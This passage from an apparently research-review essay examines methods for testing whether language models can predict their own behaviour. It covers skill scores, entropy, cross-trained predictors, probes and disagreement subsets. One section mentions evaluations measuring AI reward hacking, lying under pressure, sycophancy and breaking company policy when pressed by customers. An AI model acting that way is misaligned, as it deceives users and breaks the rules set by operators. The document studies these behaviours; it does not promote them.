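$$\mathrm{NLD} = \frac{\ell_{\text{patched}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}{\ell_{\text{source}} - \ell_{\text{target}}}$$

where $\ell$ is the model's score for the relevant output. A value of 0 means that the copying had no effect, and 1 means that it fully reproduced the source prompt's result. They made the same change while the model was answering the question about its behaviour, which quotes the same prompt.

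Across layers and tokens, the correlation between the effects on the answer and on the explanation was 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty, 0.53 in the model trained without it, and 0.20 in the original Qwen. The low correlation in the original shows that quoting the same prompt isn't enough to make the effects similar.

The 0.89 figure is for the answer with the hint present. To explain its behaviour, the model must also work out its answer without the hint, and the evidence for a shared process is weaker for that answer. The largest effects were about half the size, and the correlation appeared only when the researchers copied from a "would change" prompt into a "would not change" prompt. They don't know why it was absent in the other direction, though this test was noisier because the positions they patched didn't contain matching text.

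### A penalty that did not improve prediction

*Would this change your answer?* also tests a KL penalty in a preliminary run that trains Qwen3-8B to predict whether an edit to a prompt would change its behaviour. On 1% of training samples, the researchers penalised changes in the model's responses to general chat data. This kept the KL divergence from the original model to 0.03 on held-out conversations, about what compressing the weights from 16 to 4 bits each would cause. It also preserved the model's ability to reason before answering, which ordinary fine-tuning on this data damages.

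The penalty didn't make the model better at predicting its own behaviour. The researchers think this is perhaps to be expected, since their comparison with cross-trained models had shown no sign of privileged access. A model that relies on what it learned from its training data gains little from keeping its own processing unchanged. The result also suggests that outdated labels weren't limiting the model's accuracy.

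This doesn't contradict Guo and colleagues, who asked which behaviour the explanations fit better, not whether the penalty raised accuracy. The penalty is useful as a control even if it doesn't raise accuracy. If the old and new behaviour are nearly identical, it hardly matters which one researchers use for training or scoring, and they don't have to keep collecting new labels.

A small KL divergence doesn't guarantee identical answers, though. If a model gives "cat" a probability of 51% and "bear" 49%, and training swaps the two probabilities, the divergence is only 0.0008, but the model's answer at temperature 0 changes from "cat" to "bear". Researchers who use a penalty should still re-elicit the behaviour and count how many properties changed.

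The penalty can also give the two predictors different evidence. If researchers apply it on prompts like those in the test, the self-trained model is trained on the original model's full answer probabilities, while the cross-trained model is trained only on a property of each answer. The self-trained model already produced those probabilities before training, so it probably learns little from them. Training the cross-trained model to reproduce the same probabilities, in addition to training it on the hypothetical questions, would remove this difference.

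## Checking whether the behaviour became easier to predict

Self-prediction training can change a target model's answers and also make them more uniform. For example, a model that used to name thirty different animals might now name only ten. It would then predict itself more accurately even if it had learned nothing about itself, but other predictors would also predict it more accurately.

The training records may also be easier to learn from for the model that produced them. This could help only the self-trained model, because the cross-trained model learns from another model's answers. Measuring how varied the answers are wouldn't detect this advantage.

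### Entropy

Entropy measures how widely answers are spread over the possible values. If $p_v$ is the share of prompts on which a behaviour property has the value $v$, the entropy in bits is

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v$$

Entropy is zero if the value never varies, and it is highest when all the values are equally common. Suppose the second character of a target's answers is "o" on 40% of prompts, "a" on 30%, "i" on 20% and "e" on 10%. The entropy is 1.85 bits. If training changes these shares to 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, the entropy falls to 1.53 bits, and the most-common-answer baseline rises from 40% to 60%.

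The baseline depends only on how often the most common value occurs, so two properties can have the same baseline but different entropies. For example, a property with two values at 60% and 40% has an entropy of 0.97 bits. A property with one value at 60% and four at 10% each has the same baseline but an entropy of 1.77 bits. Researchers should therefore report both the baseline and the entropy.

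### Skill scores

A skill score adjusts accuracy for the baseline. If $A$ is the accuracy and $b$ is the baseline,

$$S = \frac{A - b}{1 - b}$$

This is the share of the possible improvement over the baseline that the predictor achieves. Suppose accuracy rises from 45% to 62% while the commonest answer's share rises from 40% to 60%. The skill score falls:

$$\frac{0.45 - 0.40}{1 - 0.40} = 0.083 \qquad \frac{0.62 - 0.60}{1 - 0.60} = 0.05$$

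So a gain of 17 points in accuracy can hide a loss of skill.

*Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) uses a simpler version, $A - b$, to compare models on questions about their own behaviour. In the paper's example, a model whose answer changes on only 5% of edited prompts could score 95% by always predicting "no change". For numerical predictions, the baseline is the average of the true values instead of the most common value.

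The two versions can move in opposite directions. If accuracy rises from 52% to 70% while the baseline rises from 40% to 60%, the simple difference falls from 12 to 10 points, but the skill score rises from 0.20 to 0.25. Dividing by $1 - b$ also magnifies noise when the baseline is high. A one-point error in accuracy changes the skill score by 0.017 when the baseline is 40%, but by 0.2 when it is 95%. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* notes this problem for its own score, which has the same form.

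*Strangers to Themselves* includes a replication of the training method of Binder and colleagues on four newer models, using about 30,000 examples per model. The skill scores below follow from its published accuracies and baselines, which are in per cent:

| Model | Baseline | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Skill before | Skill after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 43.2 | 45.8 | 73.6 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
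| Qwen3-30B | 42.6 | 34.2 | 70.2 | −0.15 | 0.48 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 38.7 | 52.9 | 64.7 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 38.4 | 62.2 | 71.4 | 0.39 | 0.54 |

The study gives only one baseline per model, so these scores rely on the assumption that training didn't change it. Llama's skill would have stayed at 0.05 only if the most common answer's share had risen from 43% to about 72%. A change that large seems unlikely, but researchers could easily rule it out by publishing the baselines from before and after training.

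### Which comparisons are affected

If training makes a model's behaviour more uniform, this inflates the measured gain in self-prediction accuracy. Binder and colleagues report that GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting itself rose from 32.6% to 49.4%. The first figure measures predictions against the model's answers before training, and the second against its answers after training. Some of the rise could come from the second set of answers being easier to predict.

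It also inflates comparisons between old and new behaviour. If a predictor gives the value $v$ on a share $q_v$ of the prompts, and its predictions are unrelated to individual prompts, it will match the target at a rate of

$$\sum_v q_v\, p_v$$

A predictor might guess "o" 60% of the time, "a" 20%, "i" 15% and "e" 5%, with no information about any particular answer. It would match the new answers in the earlier example 42.5% of the time and the old ones 33.5% of the time because of these frequencies alone, so it would seem to follow the change in behaviour.

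The comparison between a self-trained and a cross-trained model is much safer because both predict the same target. If the target's answers become easier to predict by the same amount for both models, the gap in their accuracy doesn't change, but it shrinks if the answers become easier because there are more items that both models get right. Suppose the self-trained model leads by 20 points on difficult items and both models are always right on easy ones. If the share of easy items rises from 10% to 40%, the overall gap falls from 18 points to 12.

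Greater predictability can still widen the accuracy gap between the two predictors if it helps one more than the other. For example, the self-trained model might learn a new pattern in the answers that the cross-trained model fails to learn.

### Simple rules

A target can be easy to predict even if its answers are varied, and neither entropy nor the baseline would show this. Suppose the target continues every list of animals by repeating the last animal, and each of eight animals comes last equally often. The entropy of its answers is 3 bits and the baseline is only 12.5%, but anyone who knows the rule can predict every answer.

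Binder and colleagues consider whether self-trained models succeed by learning such rules. They argue that, if so, a more capable cross-trained model should learn them too, and the self-prediction advantage should disappear. They find that the advantage persists across different pairs of models.

This reply defends the cross-prediction experiment convincingly for a rule like "repeat the last item", which a model could learn from lists of countries and apply to lists of animals. It is less convincing if the target follows a rule only on the test tasks, because the cross-trained model never sees records of those tasks, while the self-trained model could still follow the rule by answering the quoted prompt itself. The reply also doesn't apply to the experiment in which the researchers changed GPT-4o's behaviour using Claude's answers, because that experiment had no cross-trained model.

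Researchers could look for simple rules by training a small classifier to predict the target's answers from the prompts, once with the old answers and once with the new. If the classifier does much better on the new answers, the behaviour has become simpler in a way that entropy may not have measured.

### Rebalancing the test set

Training might make behaviour more uniform, so Binder and colleagues rebalanced the test set. This generally means removing prompts with common answers until the answers before and after training are equally varied.

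Suppose 60 out of 100 new answers have "o" as their second character, and the researchers want to reduce that share to 40%. They can keep the other 40 prompts and a random 27 of the 60, leaving 67. Each prompt has both an old answer and a new one, so removing prompts changes both distributions, and the researchers need to recheck both. They should choose which prompts to remove without looking at the predictions.

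Binder and colleagues say in the main text of their preprint that they matched the entropy of the untrained and trained models' behaviour and that the results held. But the results they cite are for a different comparison, between the self-trained GPT-4o and the same model after further training on Claude's answers. This comparison uses a subset where always guessing the most common answer would be equally accurate for both models. On this subset, the further-trained model's predictions still fit its new behaviour better than its old behaviour.

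The rebalancing therefore makes the changed-behaviour result, in which GPT-4o's predictions fit its new behaviour 13.7 points better than its old behaviour, less vulnerable to this confound. It doesn't show how much of the earlier rise in GPT-4o's self-prediction accuracy, from 32.6% to 49.4%, came from more predictable answers. The cross-prediction gap doesn't depend on that rise.

Matching the baseline may also leave differences among the less common answers. A more direct check would be to shuffle GPT-4o's predictions among prompts that ask about the same property, then compare the shuffled predictions with the old and new answers. Any lead for the new behaviour that remained after shuffling would come from the frequencies of the answers, and the researchers could subtract it from the 13.7-point lead.

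### Subtracting an outside predictor's gain

*Strangers to Themselves* controls for predictability by predicting the target model's behaviour from the average measured behaviour of other models, without querying the target. This predictor doesn't change when the target is fine-tuned, so if it becomes more accurate afterwards, the target's behaviour must have become more typical of models in general.

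The researchers tested their four fine-tuned models on DiscrimEval, which measures how a model's decisions vary with the demographic group of the person concerned. Each model described its own tendencies, and the researchers calculated the correlation between its descriptions and its measured behaviour. The figures below are changes in correlation after fine-tuning:

| Model | Model's own description | Average of other models | Difference |
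|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | +0.218 | +0.126 | +0.092 |
| Gemma-4-31B | +0.408 | +0.119 | +0.289 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | +0.113 | +0.049 | +0.065 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +0.040 | −0.095 | +0.135 |

More than half of Llama's apparent gain came from its behaviour becoming more typical. Only the remaining 0.092 could reflect better self-knowledge.

Most of DeepSeek's 0.135 difference comes from the outside predictor getting worse, while DeepSeek's own descriptions hardly improved. In another run, Llama's behaviour moved so far from other models' behaviour that the outside predictor's correlation fell from 0.70 to 0.53, and the researchers consider the resulting difference uninterpretable. The same appendix omits Llama's and Qwen's DiscrimEval results from a broader comparison because their behaviour was too unreliable to score. Gemma's gain is therefore the best evidence in the table.

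For a Llama trained with Binder and colleagues' method, the difference was essentially zero. All of the improvement in its descriptions came from its behaviour becoming more predictable.

This doesn't refute the self-prediction advantage that Binder and colleagues found. On DiscrimEval, a model predicts a general tendency across many situations, but their method trains a model to predict a property of one answer. The same kind of training raised Llama's accuracy on single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%. The subtraction also compares the model before and after training, while the self-prediction advantage compares two trained predictors on the same target. *Strangers to Themselves* doesn't include a cross-trained model in this experiment, so we can't tell whether one would have matched the self-trained Llama.

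Binder and colleagues' results allow a rough version of the same control. GPT-4o, which they trained to predict Llama 70B, matched Llama's old and new answers equally often, so Llama's answers don't seem to have become much easier for another model to predict. But if GPT-4o learned from the old answers, we would expect it to do slightly worse on the new ones, so the new answers could be slightly easier to predict despite the equal scores.

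### Training an outside explainer

Guo and colleagues checked whether Qwen3-8B's explanations fit its current behaviour better than its original behaviour simply because the current behaviour was easier to explain.

They first checked the distribution of the answers and found that each of eight categories of behaviour kept roughly the same share as before. They also calculated separate F1 scores for the cases where the answer would change without the hint and those where it wouldn't. An F1 score combines the share of a predictor's positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual cases it finds. Both scores were above 88%, whereas a model that always predicted "would not change" would have scored zero on the first.

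A fresh copy of Qwen trained to explain the changed model was right 78.5% of the time, the same as the changed model when it explained the original Qwen. Both models started as the original Qwen, and each learned from one set of labels and was tested on the behaviour those labels described. The equal scores suggest that the new behaviour was no easier to learn than the original.

The test is slightly biased towards the original behaviour, because both explainers started out behaving exactly like the original Qwen. Even if neither behaviour were inherently easier to predict, we might expect a lower score on the changed one. Training an unrelated model, such as Llama, on each set of labels would be a more neutral comparison.

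### Learning from a model's own answers

The checks so far don't test whether a model learns more from its own records than another model would. Research on other tasks suggests that it does, but not consistently.

In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language*, Ren, Wu and Liu (2024) fine-tuned Mistral 7B on solutions to school maths problems. The model solved 43.4% of test problems after training on human solutions, 59.7% after training on GPT-4's and 58.6% after Claude's. The AI-written solutions had lower perplexity, meaning Mistral already gave them a higher probability before training. *Mitigating Forgetting in LLM Fine-Tuning via Low-Perplexity Token Learning* (2025) reports that models' own outputs also have lower perplexity than the reference answers, and suggests that training on them changes the weights less.

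Mistral learned well from two unrelated models, so the benefit of low perplexity isn't limited to a model's own text. Perplexity also matters less when the labels are short, because a label such as "o" is the same text whether it came from Llama or GPT-4o.

In a more relevant comparison, Alemohammad, Chen and colleagues (*Not All Synthetic Data Is Yours to Learn From*, 2026) trained Qwen2.5-0.5B on text that different models had generated without a prompt. Its own text improved its benchmark scores most, followed by text from the larger Qwen2.5-7B. Text from the newer Qwen3-8B helped less, and text from Llama-3.2-1B often lowered the scores. Qwen's text didn't help a Llama model more than Llama's own text did, so Qwen's text wasn't simply better.

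Perplexity doesn't explain this ranking. At one sampling temperature, Qwen assigned similarly low probabilities to its own text and Llama's, with average negative log-probabilities of 9.10 and 9.01 per token, but only its own text improved its reasoning scores. The study measured general ability, not whether a model could predict the source of the text.

### Hidden patterns in the records

Subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait or skill from a teacher's outputs that don't appear to contain it, raises a related possibility. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a Qwen model learned to count letters better from text generated by a copy of itself that had been trained on that skill. Its accuracy reached 59.8% in the strongest version, a gain of 32.5 points. A Nemotron model trained on text from a Qwen teacher scored 9.5%, about the same as before. It reached 80.9% when trained directly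 on letter counting, so it could learn the skill.

If a target's records contain similar hidden patterns, the self-trained model could learn something from them that the cross-trained model can't. The evidence on whether this requires a shared starting model is mixed. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between small Pythia models with different initial weights, data orders and sizes. When students learned from the teacher's full probabilities, same-model pairs had no consistent advantage. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) concludes that transfer is strongest between models with a shared base, although there is decent evidence of transfer between different models. It also found stronger transfer with LoRA, which Binder and colleagues used for Llama, than with full fine-tuning, especially at low ranks.

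Single-letter records leave less room for hidden patterns than long texts do, but 30,000 of them might still carry some. Researchers could test this by fine-tuning two copies of the same base model on different data until they often give different answers, then running the cross-prediction experiment between them. If each copy still predicted itself better, a shared starting point alone wouldn't be enough for a model to learn what it needed from the other's records.

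### Practice at extracting the property

A model could also learn more from its own records for a simpler reason. Suppose Llama would answer "horse" to a prompt and GPT-4o would answer "pig". Training on the label "o" gives Llama good practice at finding the second letter of its answer, but the label conflicts with the "i" in GPT-4o's answer. After thousands of such examples, GPT-4o might be worse at extracting letters and so score lower on any target.

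Some results are consistent with this. GPT-4o's predictions matched its own behaviour 42% of the time after training on Llama's records, compared with 49.4% after training on its own. Guo and colleagues found that Qwen became less accurate at explaining itself after training on Llama's explanations, and they attribute this to Llama's labels acting as noise. But GPT-4o may also have learned real facts about Llama, which would make its predictions match its own behaviour less often.

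A model's own labels don't always give it an advantage. In *Would this change your answer?*, Qwen and Llama predicted each other as well as they predicted themselves. They judged yes/no claims about behaviour, so they may have needed less practice at extracting a property.

To isolate this effect, researchers could add the same extraction exercises to both models' training data. Each exercise would state an answer, such as "horse", and ask for its second character. The label would be correct for both models, whichever animal they would have named. After training, they could put the target's answers in the prompt and check that both predictors extract the property equally well. If they do, and the self-trained model still predicts the target better without seeing those answers, the other model's poorer practice at extraction can't explain the difference.

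## Choosing questions on which models differ

A person's account of their own behaviour can be accurate without drawing on anything private. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, reviewed experiments in which people reported what had influenced their judgements, and compared some of these reports with guesses by outside observers. In an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, women read a long application from a woman seeking a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied five details, including whether the applicant was attractive, had excellent academic credentials or had spilled coffee during her interview. The readers rated the applicant on four qualities and reported how much each detail had affected each rating. The observers never saw the application and answered only general questions, such as how much a person's good looks would affect their liking for that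 person.

Different readers saw different versions, so the researchers could calculate each detail's true effect on the ratings. These are the correlations across the five details:

| Rating | Readers' reports and true effects | Readers' reports and observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |

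The observers were as accurate as the readers about intelligence, where their guesses had a correlation of 0.98 with the true effects, and about as inaccurate on the other ratings. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups relied on common beliefs about what influences such judgements, and that these beliefs happened to be right for intelligence. They propose counting a report as evidence of awareness only if it is more accurate than the guesses of observers who have a general description of the situation. The experiment is a coarse test, though, because the correlations compare group averages over only five details. Anything a reader knew that was true only of herself would mostly have averaged out.

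### Two errors from shared behaviour

Behaviour that models share causes two opposite errors in self-prediction experiments. The first is to see self-knowledge where there is none. A model that predicts it would refuse to help someone build a bomb is probably right, but the same prediction would be right about almost any chatbot. The model could have based it on the prompt, or on what it has read about AI systems.

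The other error is to include too many questions on which the models behave alike, which can hide self-knowledge. Like easy questions, these shrink the self-trained model's overall lead, because the other model can get them right by predicting its own behavior. If the self-trained model leads by 20 points on questions where the models differ and by none on the rest, its overall lead is 4 points when the models behave alike on 80% of questions and 1 point when they behave alike on 95%.

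A capable cross-trained model guards against the first error, because it can use the same general knowledge. It does nothing about the second.

### Asking about AI agents in general

The main study in *Strangers to Themselves* measures how much of a model's self-description is general knowledge. It has twelve entries, made up of six small or mid-sized models and three frontier models tested both with and without reasoning. Its nine evaluations include tests of demographic bias, reward hacking, lying under pressure and breaking company policy. Each evaluation measures the rate of a behaviour under several conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the conditions are exam subjects, and the rate is how often the model abandons a correct answer when the user objects.

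The researchers asked each model to predict its own rates. They also asked it the same thing about "capable AI agents in general", and checked how well the other models' answers about themselves predicted this model. The table gives the correlations with the model's measured behaviour, averaged over models and evaluations:

| Information given | Asked about itself | Asked about AI agents in general | Average of other models' answers about themselves |
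|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| Exact test questions | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.35 |

With the exact questions, removing the model from the question made no detectable difference (paired difference −0.03, 95% confidence interval −0.10 to 0.03). Averaging many models' answers cancels out some of their individual errors, while the target has only its own answer, so the 0.35 in the last column is less damaging than it looks. Comparing the target with one other model at a time is fairer, and the target was ahead by only 0.02 in that comparison.

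Records of past behaviour gave models no advantage in predicting themselves either. When the researchers showed models their own measured rates on other conditions, the models' self-predictions correlated at 0.19 with their behaviour. Predictions by Claude Sonnet 4, as an outside analyst given the same records, correlated at 0.28.

Comparing the question about the model with the question about AI agents in general introduces two confounds. The general question asks about "100 capable AI agents", which might encourage more graded answers, and it still describes the situation using "you", so a model might answer for itself anyway. The researchers therefore rewrote the description in the third person and changed only the subject of the final question. On the six smaller models and five evaluations, answers about the model itself had a correlation of 0.37 with the exact questions, and answers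 about a typical AI assistant had a correlation of 0.38.

The wording did change the answers. Given only a description, models predicted a rate of exactly zero in 72% of their answers about themselves, compared with 49% when only the subject of the question changed. To find out whether such changes contain self-knowledge, let $s_i$ be a model's prediction about itself in condition $i$, $g_i$ its prediction about AI agents in general, $y_i$ its measured rate and $\bar{y}_i$ the average rate of the other models. If asking about "you" brings in knowledge of how this model differs from others, then

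$$\mathrm{corr}(s_i - g_i,\; y_i - \bar{y}_i) > 0$$

The four versions of this test gave values between −0.03 and 0.05, none clearly different from zero. The test is useful for any self-prediction experiment because it focuses on the part of the behaviour that other models don't share.

### How much there is to know about one model

A null result means little if the models hardly differ. *Strangers to Themselves* estimates how much of the behaviour in each evaluation is specific to one model:

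$$\text{model-specific share} = 1 - \left(\frac{r_{\text{pool}}}{c}\right)^2$$

$r_{\text{pool}}$ is the correlation between the model's rates and the average rates of the other models. The noise ceiling $c$ is the highest correlation a perfect predictor could reach, given the random error in the measured rates. If $r_{\text{pool}}$ is 0.6 and $c$ is 0.8, the other models' behaviour accounts for 56% of the reliable variation, and the remaining 44% is specific to this model.

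The share was about 0.04 for accuracy on exam questions, where models mostly agree on which subjects are hard, and about 0.10 for reward hacking. It was highest, up to about 0.97, in a simulated airline service desk where a customer presses the model to break the airline's rules. On exam accuracy, even perfect self-knowledge could therefore add almost nothing to a prediction based on the other models' behaviour.

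Because the shares depend on which models are in the pool and on the estimated noise ceilings, the researchers use them only to rank the evaluations. They also treat each share as an upper limit, because a model may have stable quirks it could never report.

The airline evaluations should be the best place to look for self-knowledge, but they have only seven test conditions per model. With seven conditions, the correlation between two unrelated sets of numbers has a standard deviation of about 0.4. The models also saw only the opening of each conversation, so they had to forecast how a long exchange would develop. In the two evaluations, predictions about the model itself had correlations of 0.11 and 0.22 with its behaviour, compared with −0.09 and 0.02 for predictions about AI agents in general. This difference is not clear evidence of self-knowledge, because other models' answers about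 themselves predicted the model's behaviour about as well or better, with correlations of 0.24 and 0.21.

The study did find a small correlation (0.12) between models' self-predictions from the exact questions and their behaviour, after statistically controlling for the other models' average behaviour. Most of this correlation came from the demographic bias and sycophancy evaluations. It could come from slight self-knowledge or from reading the questions in a way that the other models' average doesn't capture.

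### Single answers and general tendencies

In *Strangers to Themselves*, training Llama-3.3-70B with Binder and colleagues' method raised its accuracy in predicting single answers from 45.8% to 73.6%, but barely improved its predictions of its general tendencies. The correlation between those predictions and the model's behaviour rose from 0.18 to 0.19 when the model had only a description, and from 0.45 to 0.50 when it had the exact questions. In the other three models, these correlations changed by between −0.07 and 0.07, with no consistent direction.

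The researchers suggest an explanation they haven't tested. A model computes its answer to a prompt while processing that prompt, so training only has to connect the answer to the report. It never computes how often it would give in to users across a hundred conversations, so training has no such rate to connect to the report. As one test, they propose having the model write out its answer to each question before it predicts the rate. If this made the predictions much better, the model could already simulate its behaviour but didn't do so unprompted.

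An experiment's questions therefore have to test the kind of behavior its conclusion is about. Success at predicting the second character of an answer is poor evidence that a model can describe how it would behave as an agent, even if the self-prediction advantage is real.

### Predictors that see only the input

An input-only predictor tests whether the answer can be predicted from the prompt alone. Singh and colleagues applied this control to an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues (2025) on whether a model can report its own internal states. Ji-An and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B short first-person statements, some of which describe wrongdoing. They trained a linear classifier to distinguish those statements from the rest using the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers it computes while reading. They then labelled each statement by where its hidden state lay along the classifier's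 direction. After seeing labelled examples in its prompt, the model labelled new statements with accuracy well above chance.

The labels come from hidden states, but they also roughly track whether a statement describes wrongdoing. A model could therefore do well by classifying statements as wrongdoing or not, without using information about its own states. Singh and colleagues removed this shortcut by shuffling the wrongdoing labels before training the classifier. The classifier still picks out a direction in the model's hidden states, but that direction no longer corresponds to an obvious feature of the text. With the shuffled labels, the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B fell close to the baseline of always giving the most common answer.

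In another version of the experiment, the labels came from the directions along which the hidden states vary most. The researchers trained small classifiers on the statement's input embeddings, the numbers that represent each token before the model processes the tokens together. With the same number of examples, these classifiers did about as well as the models, and often better.

They found something similar in a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues (2026), in which a prompt contradicts a fact that the model has learned, for example by giving Rome as the capital of France. The model has to predict how strongly its internal states favour one of the two beliefs by choosing one of three categories. For the learned belief, Gemma 3 27B was right 48% of the time. A classifier that saw only the embeddings of the two names, "France" and "Rome", was right 57% of the time. This isn't a fair comparison,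 because the classifier had 450 training examples and the model had 30, but it does show that the names alone contain enough information to reach the model's score.

The same concern applies to Lindsey's test of whether a model notices when researchers add a concept to its internal states. Singh and colleagues added trials in which they left those states alone but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with a concept. Llama 3.1 70B had detected many of the real interventions with few false alarms, but it reported an intervention on its internal states in these trials too. When it could also choose "text manipulation" as an answer, it performed near chance, so it may have noticed only that something was unusual.

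These controls show that the original successes didn't require introspection, but they are weaker evidence that the models can't introspect. The rest of the network may hardly use a direction that comes from shuffled labels, so a model with some access to its internal states might still be unable to report that direction.

In a self-prediction experiment, the cross-trained model is already a kind of input-only predictor, because it sees the prompts but not the target's internal states. Adding a small classifier trained on the same records takes little extra compute. If the classifier matches the self-trained model on some property, researchers can drop that property from the argument for privileged access.

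### Predicting whether an answer will be correct

In many studies, a model predicts whether a target model will answer a question correctly. Shared behaviour is a particular problem in these studies because models tend to get the same questions wrong.

Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned models from several families on about 10,000 records of a target's successes and failures, then tested them on about 3,500 questions from MMLU. The predictors saw either the question alone or the question with the target's response. These are the results for Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3 70B, with accuracy in per cent:

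| Predictor and target | Question only: accuracy | Question only: AUROC | With response: accuracy | With response: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen predicts Qwen | 83.1 | 0.763 | 84.6 | 0.838 |
| Llama predicts Qwen | 82.8 | 0.732 | 84.4 | 0.784 |
| Llama predicts Llama | 77.6 | 0.747 | 80.7 | 0.788 |
| Qwen predicts Llama | 78.2 | 0.753 | 84.4 | 0.875 |

When the predictors see the response, Qwen is better than Llama at judging Llama. Qwen knows more of the right answers, so it can check the response against them. This setting therefore mostly tests subject knowledge, and the question-only setting is closer to self-prediction.

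The question-only accuracies are almost useless for comparing predictors, though. Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU questions correctly and Llama 78.3%, so a predictor that always predicted "correct" would do at least as well as all four. AUROC is more informative because it measures how well a predictor ranks the questions and doesn't reward this strategy. Applying the two-directional formula to the AUROC scores gives a self-prediction advantage of 0.013 for the large models, and 0.009 and 0.005 for two pairs of smaller models. All three are positive, but sampling error could easily produce advantages this small with this many questions. When the responses are visible, the large models' self-prediction advantage is −0.017.

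The paper's larger grids don't show a consistent advantage for self-prediction either. In a test of five models without fine-tuning, Qwen3-8B was the best judge of every model, including itself. Xiao and colleagues conclude that models have little or no privileged information about their own correctness, and that a predictor's strength matters more than whether it matches the model being judged.

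### Testing only where models disagree

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) argue that such tests can hide self-knowledge. They trained classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's hidden states whether a target model would answer a question correctly. A self-probe uses the target's own hidden states as the target processes the question, and an outside probe uses another model's. The main targets were Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5-7B. On the full set of questions, the self-probes had little or no advantage over the outside probes, much as Xiao and colleagues found.

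Pairs of models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of maths questions. So if Gemma's hidden states contain information about whether Gemma will succeed, a probe can use that information to predict whether Llama will succeed, and it will usually be right.

To remove this effect, Ashuach and colleagues scored the probes only on questions that one model answered correctly and the other didn't. They still used probes trained on all questions. A probe trained only on the disagreements could learn to detect the outside model's success and predict the opposite, because the two models' results always differ on those questions.

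The table shows the self-probe's lead over the best outside probe on these questions, in hundredths of AUROC, averaged over layers. It includes a larger model, Qwen3-32B, both as a target and as an outsider. Asterisks mark statistically significant leads.

| Target | Mintaka (facts) | TriviaQA (facts) | HotpotQA (facts) | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.3 | 3.4* | 2.5* | −1.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.2* | 1.8* | 2.0* | −1.1 |
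| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6 | 1.5* | 1.5* | −0.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 2.2* | 1.5* | −0.9 |

Without Qwen3-32B, all nine of the self-probes' leads on factual questions were significant. On GSM1K, a set of school maths problems, outside probes generally did better than self-probes. Ashuach and colleagues suggest that success on factual questions depends on what each model has memorised, while any model can detect the difficulty of a maths problem from its text. The self-probes' advantage on factual questions is absent in the early layers and grows in the later ones, which fits this explanation.

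The advantage is statistically significant, but the probes ranked these questions poorly. The paper gives each lead as a share of the distance between the outside probe's score and a perfect score. For Gemma on TriviaQA, the lead of 0.034 is 6.8% of that distance, so the outside probe must have scored about 0.50, which is chance, and the self-probe about 0.53. For Llama on TriviaQA, the same calculation puts both probes within about 0.02 of chance. A lead this small on a fifth of the questions would be very hard to see in the full set, which helps explain why Xiao and colleagues found none.

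The probes show that the information is in the hidden states. Privileged access would also require that the model can use it when asked whether it will get a question right, which the probes don't show.

### How selection can bias the comparison

Choosing questions on which one model succeeds and the other fails puts the outside probe, which predicts the target's success from the other model's hidden states, at a disadvantage. The probe learned from the full set of questions that the other model's success is a sign of the target's success. On the chosen questions the two models always have opposite results, so the outside probe should lose accuracy even if the target's hidden states contain no special information about its own success.

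Ashuach and colleagues consider a related objection, that the questions on which models disagree are simply harder. They reply that difficulty should hurt all probes equally, whereas the outside probes got worse by more than the self-probes did. But the misleading sign would also produce this pattern. The maths results somewhat support the paper, since the same selection produced no self-advantage there. However, the hidden states may contain less information about each model's own success in maths, and if so, they would have misled the outside probe less.

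The bias is much worse when language models predict the target by giving their own answers. Suppose two models do this and agree on 80% of questions. The self-trained model scores 100% and the cross-trained model 80%. On the disagreements alone, they score 100% and 0%. Selecting disagreements widens the gap from 20 points to 100, but resemblance to the target still explains all of it. Disagreement subsets therefore help reveal an advantage that agreement has hidden, but they can't show that the advantage comes from self-knowledge.

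Researchers can reduce the bias by leaving the cross-predicting model out of question selection. For example, they could pick questions on which Llama and Gemma disagree, then compare Llama's self-predictions with a cross-trained Qwen's predictions of Llama. Qwen's own answers played no part in the selection, so they can still match Llama's.

Random variation is another risk. Suppose two models have identical tendencies, but each gives an unusual answer 5% of the time by chance. They will disagree on 9.5% of yes/no questions:

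$$2 \times 0.05 \times 0.95 = 0.095$$

When two models' answers differ only by chance, nobody can predict on which questions they will differ. If researchers select these questions, they will find no self-prediction advantage, even if each model can otherwise predict its own behaviour better than another model can. For behaviour sampled at temperatures above zero, researchers should use one set of samples to find disagreements and another to score predictions, and keep only the disagreements that recur.

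Selection also shrinks the test set. GSM1K has about 1,000 questions, and pairs of models disagreed on only 142 to 216 of them, so an accuracy near 50% has a standard error of 3.4 to 4.2 points. Taking the best of several outside probes on so few questions tends to overstate how well outside probes predict, which may be part of why they did so well on GSM1K. Selection also changes the most-common-answer baseline. If the stronger of two models is right on three-quarters of their disagreements, always predicting that it is right scores 75% on that subset. Researchers should recalculate the baseline and also report results for the agreements and the full set.

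### Asking for the difference itself

Instead of discarding questions, researchers can remove the part of the answer that models share. In one training experiment, *Strangers to Themselves* showed a model a group of yes/no questions and asked how many more or fewer times out of 100 it would answer "yes" than a typical language model. The correct answer was the model's measured rate minus the average rate of other models. If the model answered "yes" 60 times and the others averaged 77, the correct answer was −17. With only information about how AI systems generally behave, a model has no basis for choosing an answer other than zero.

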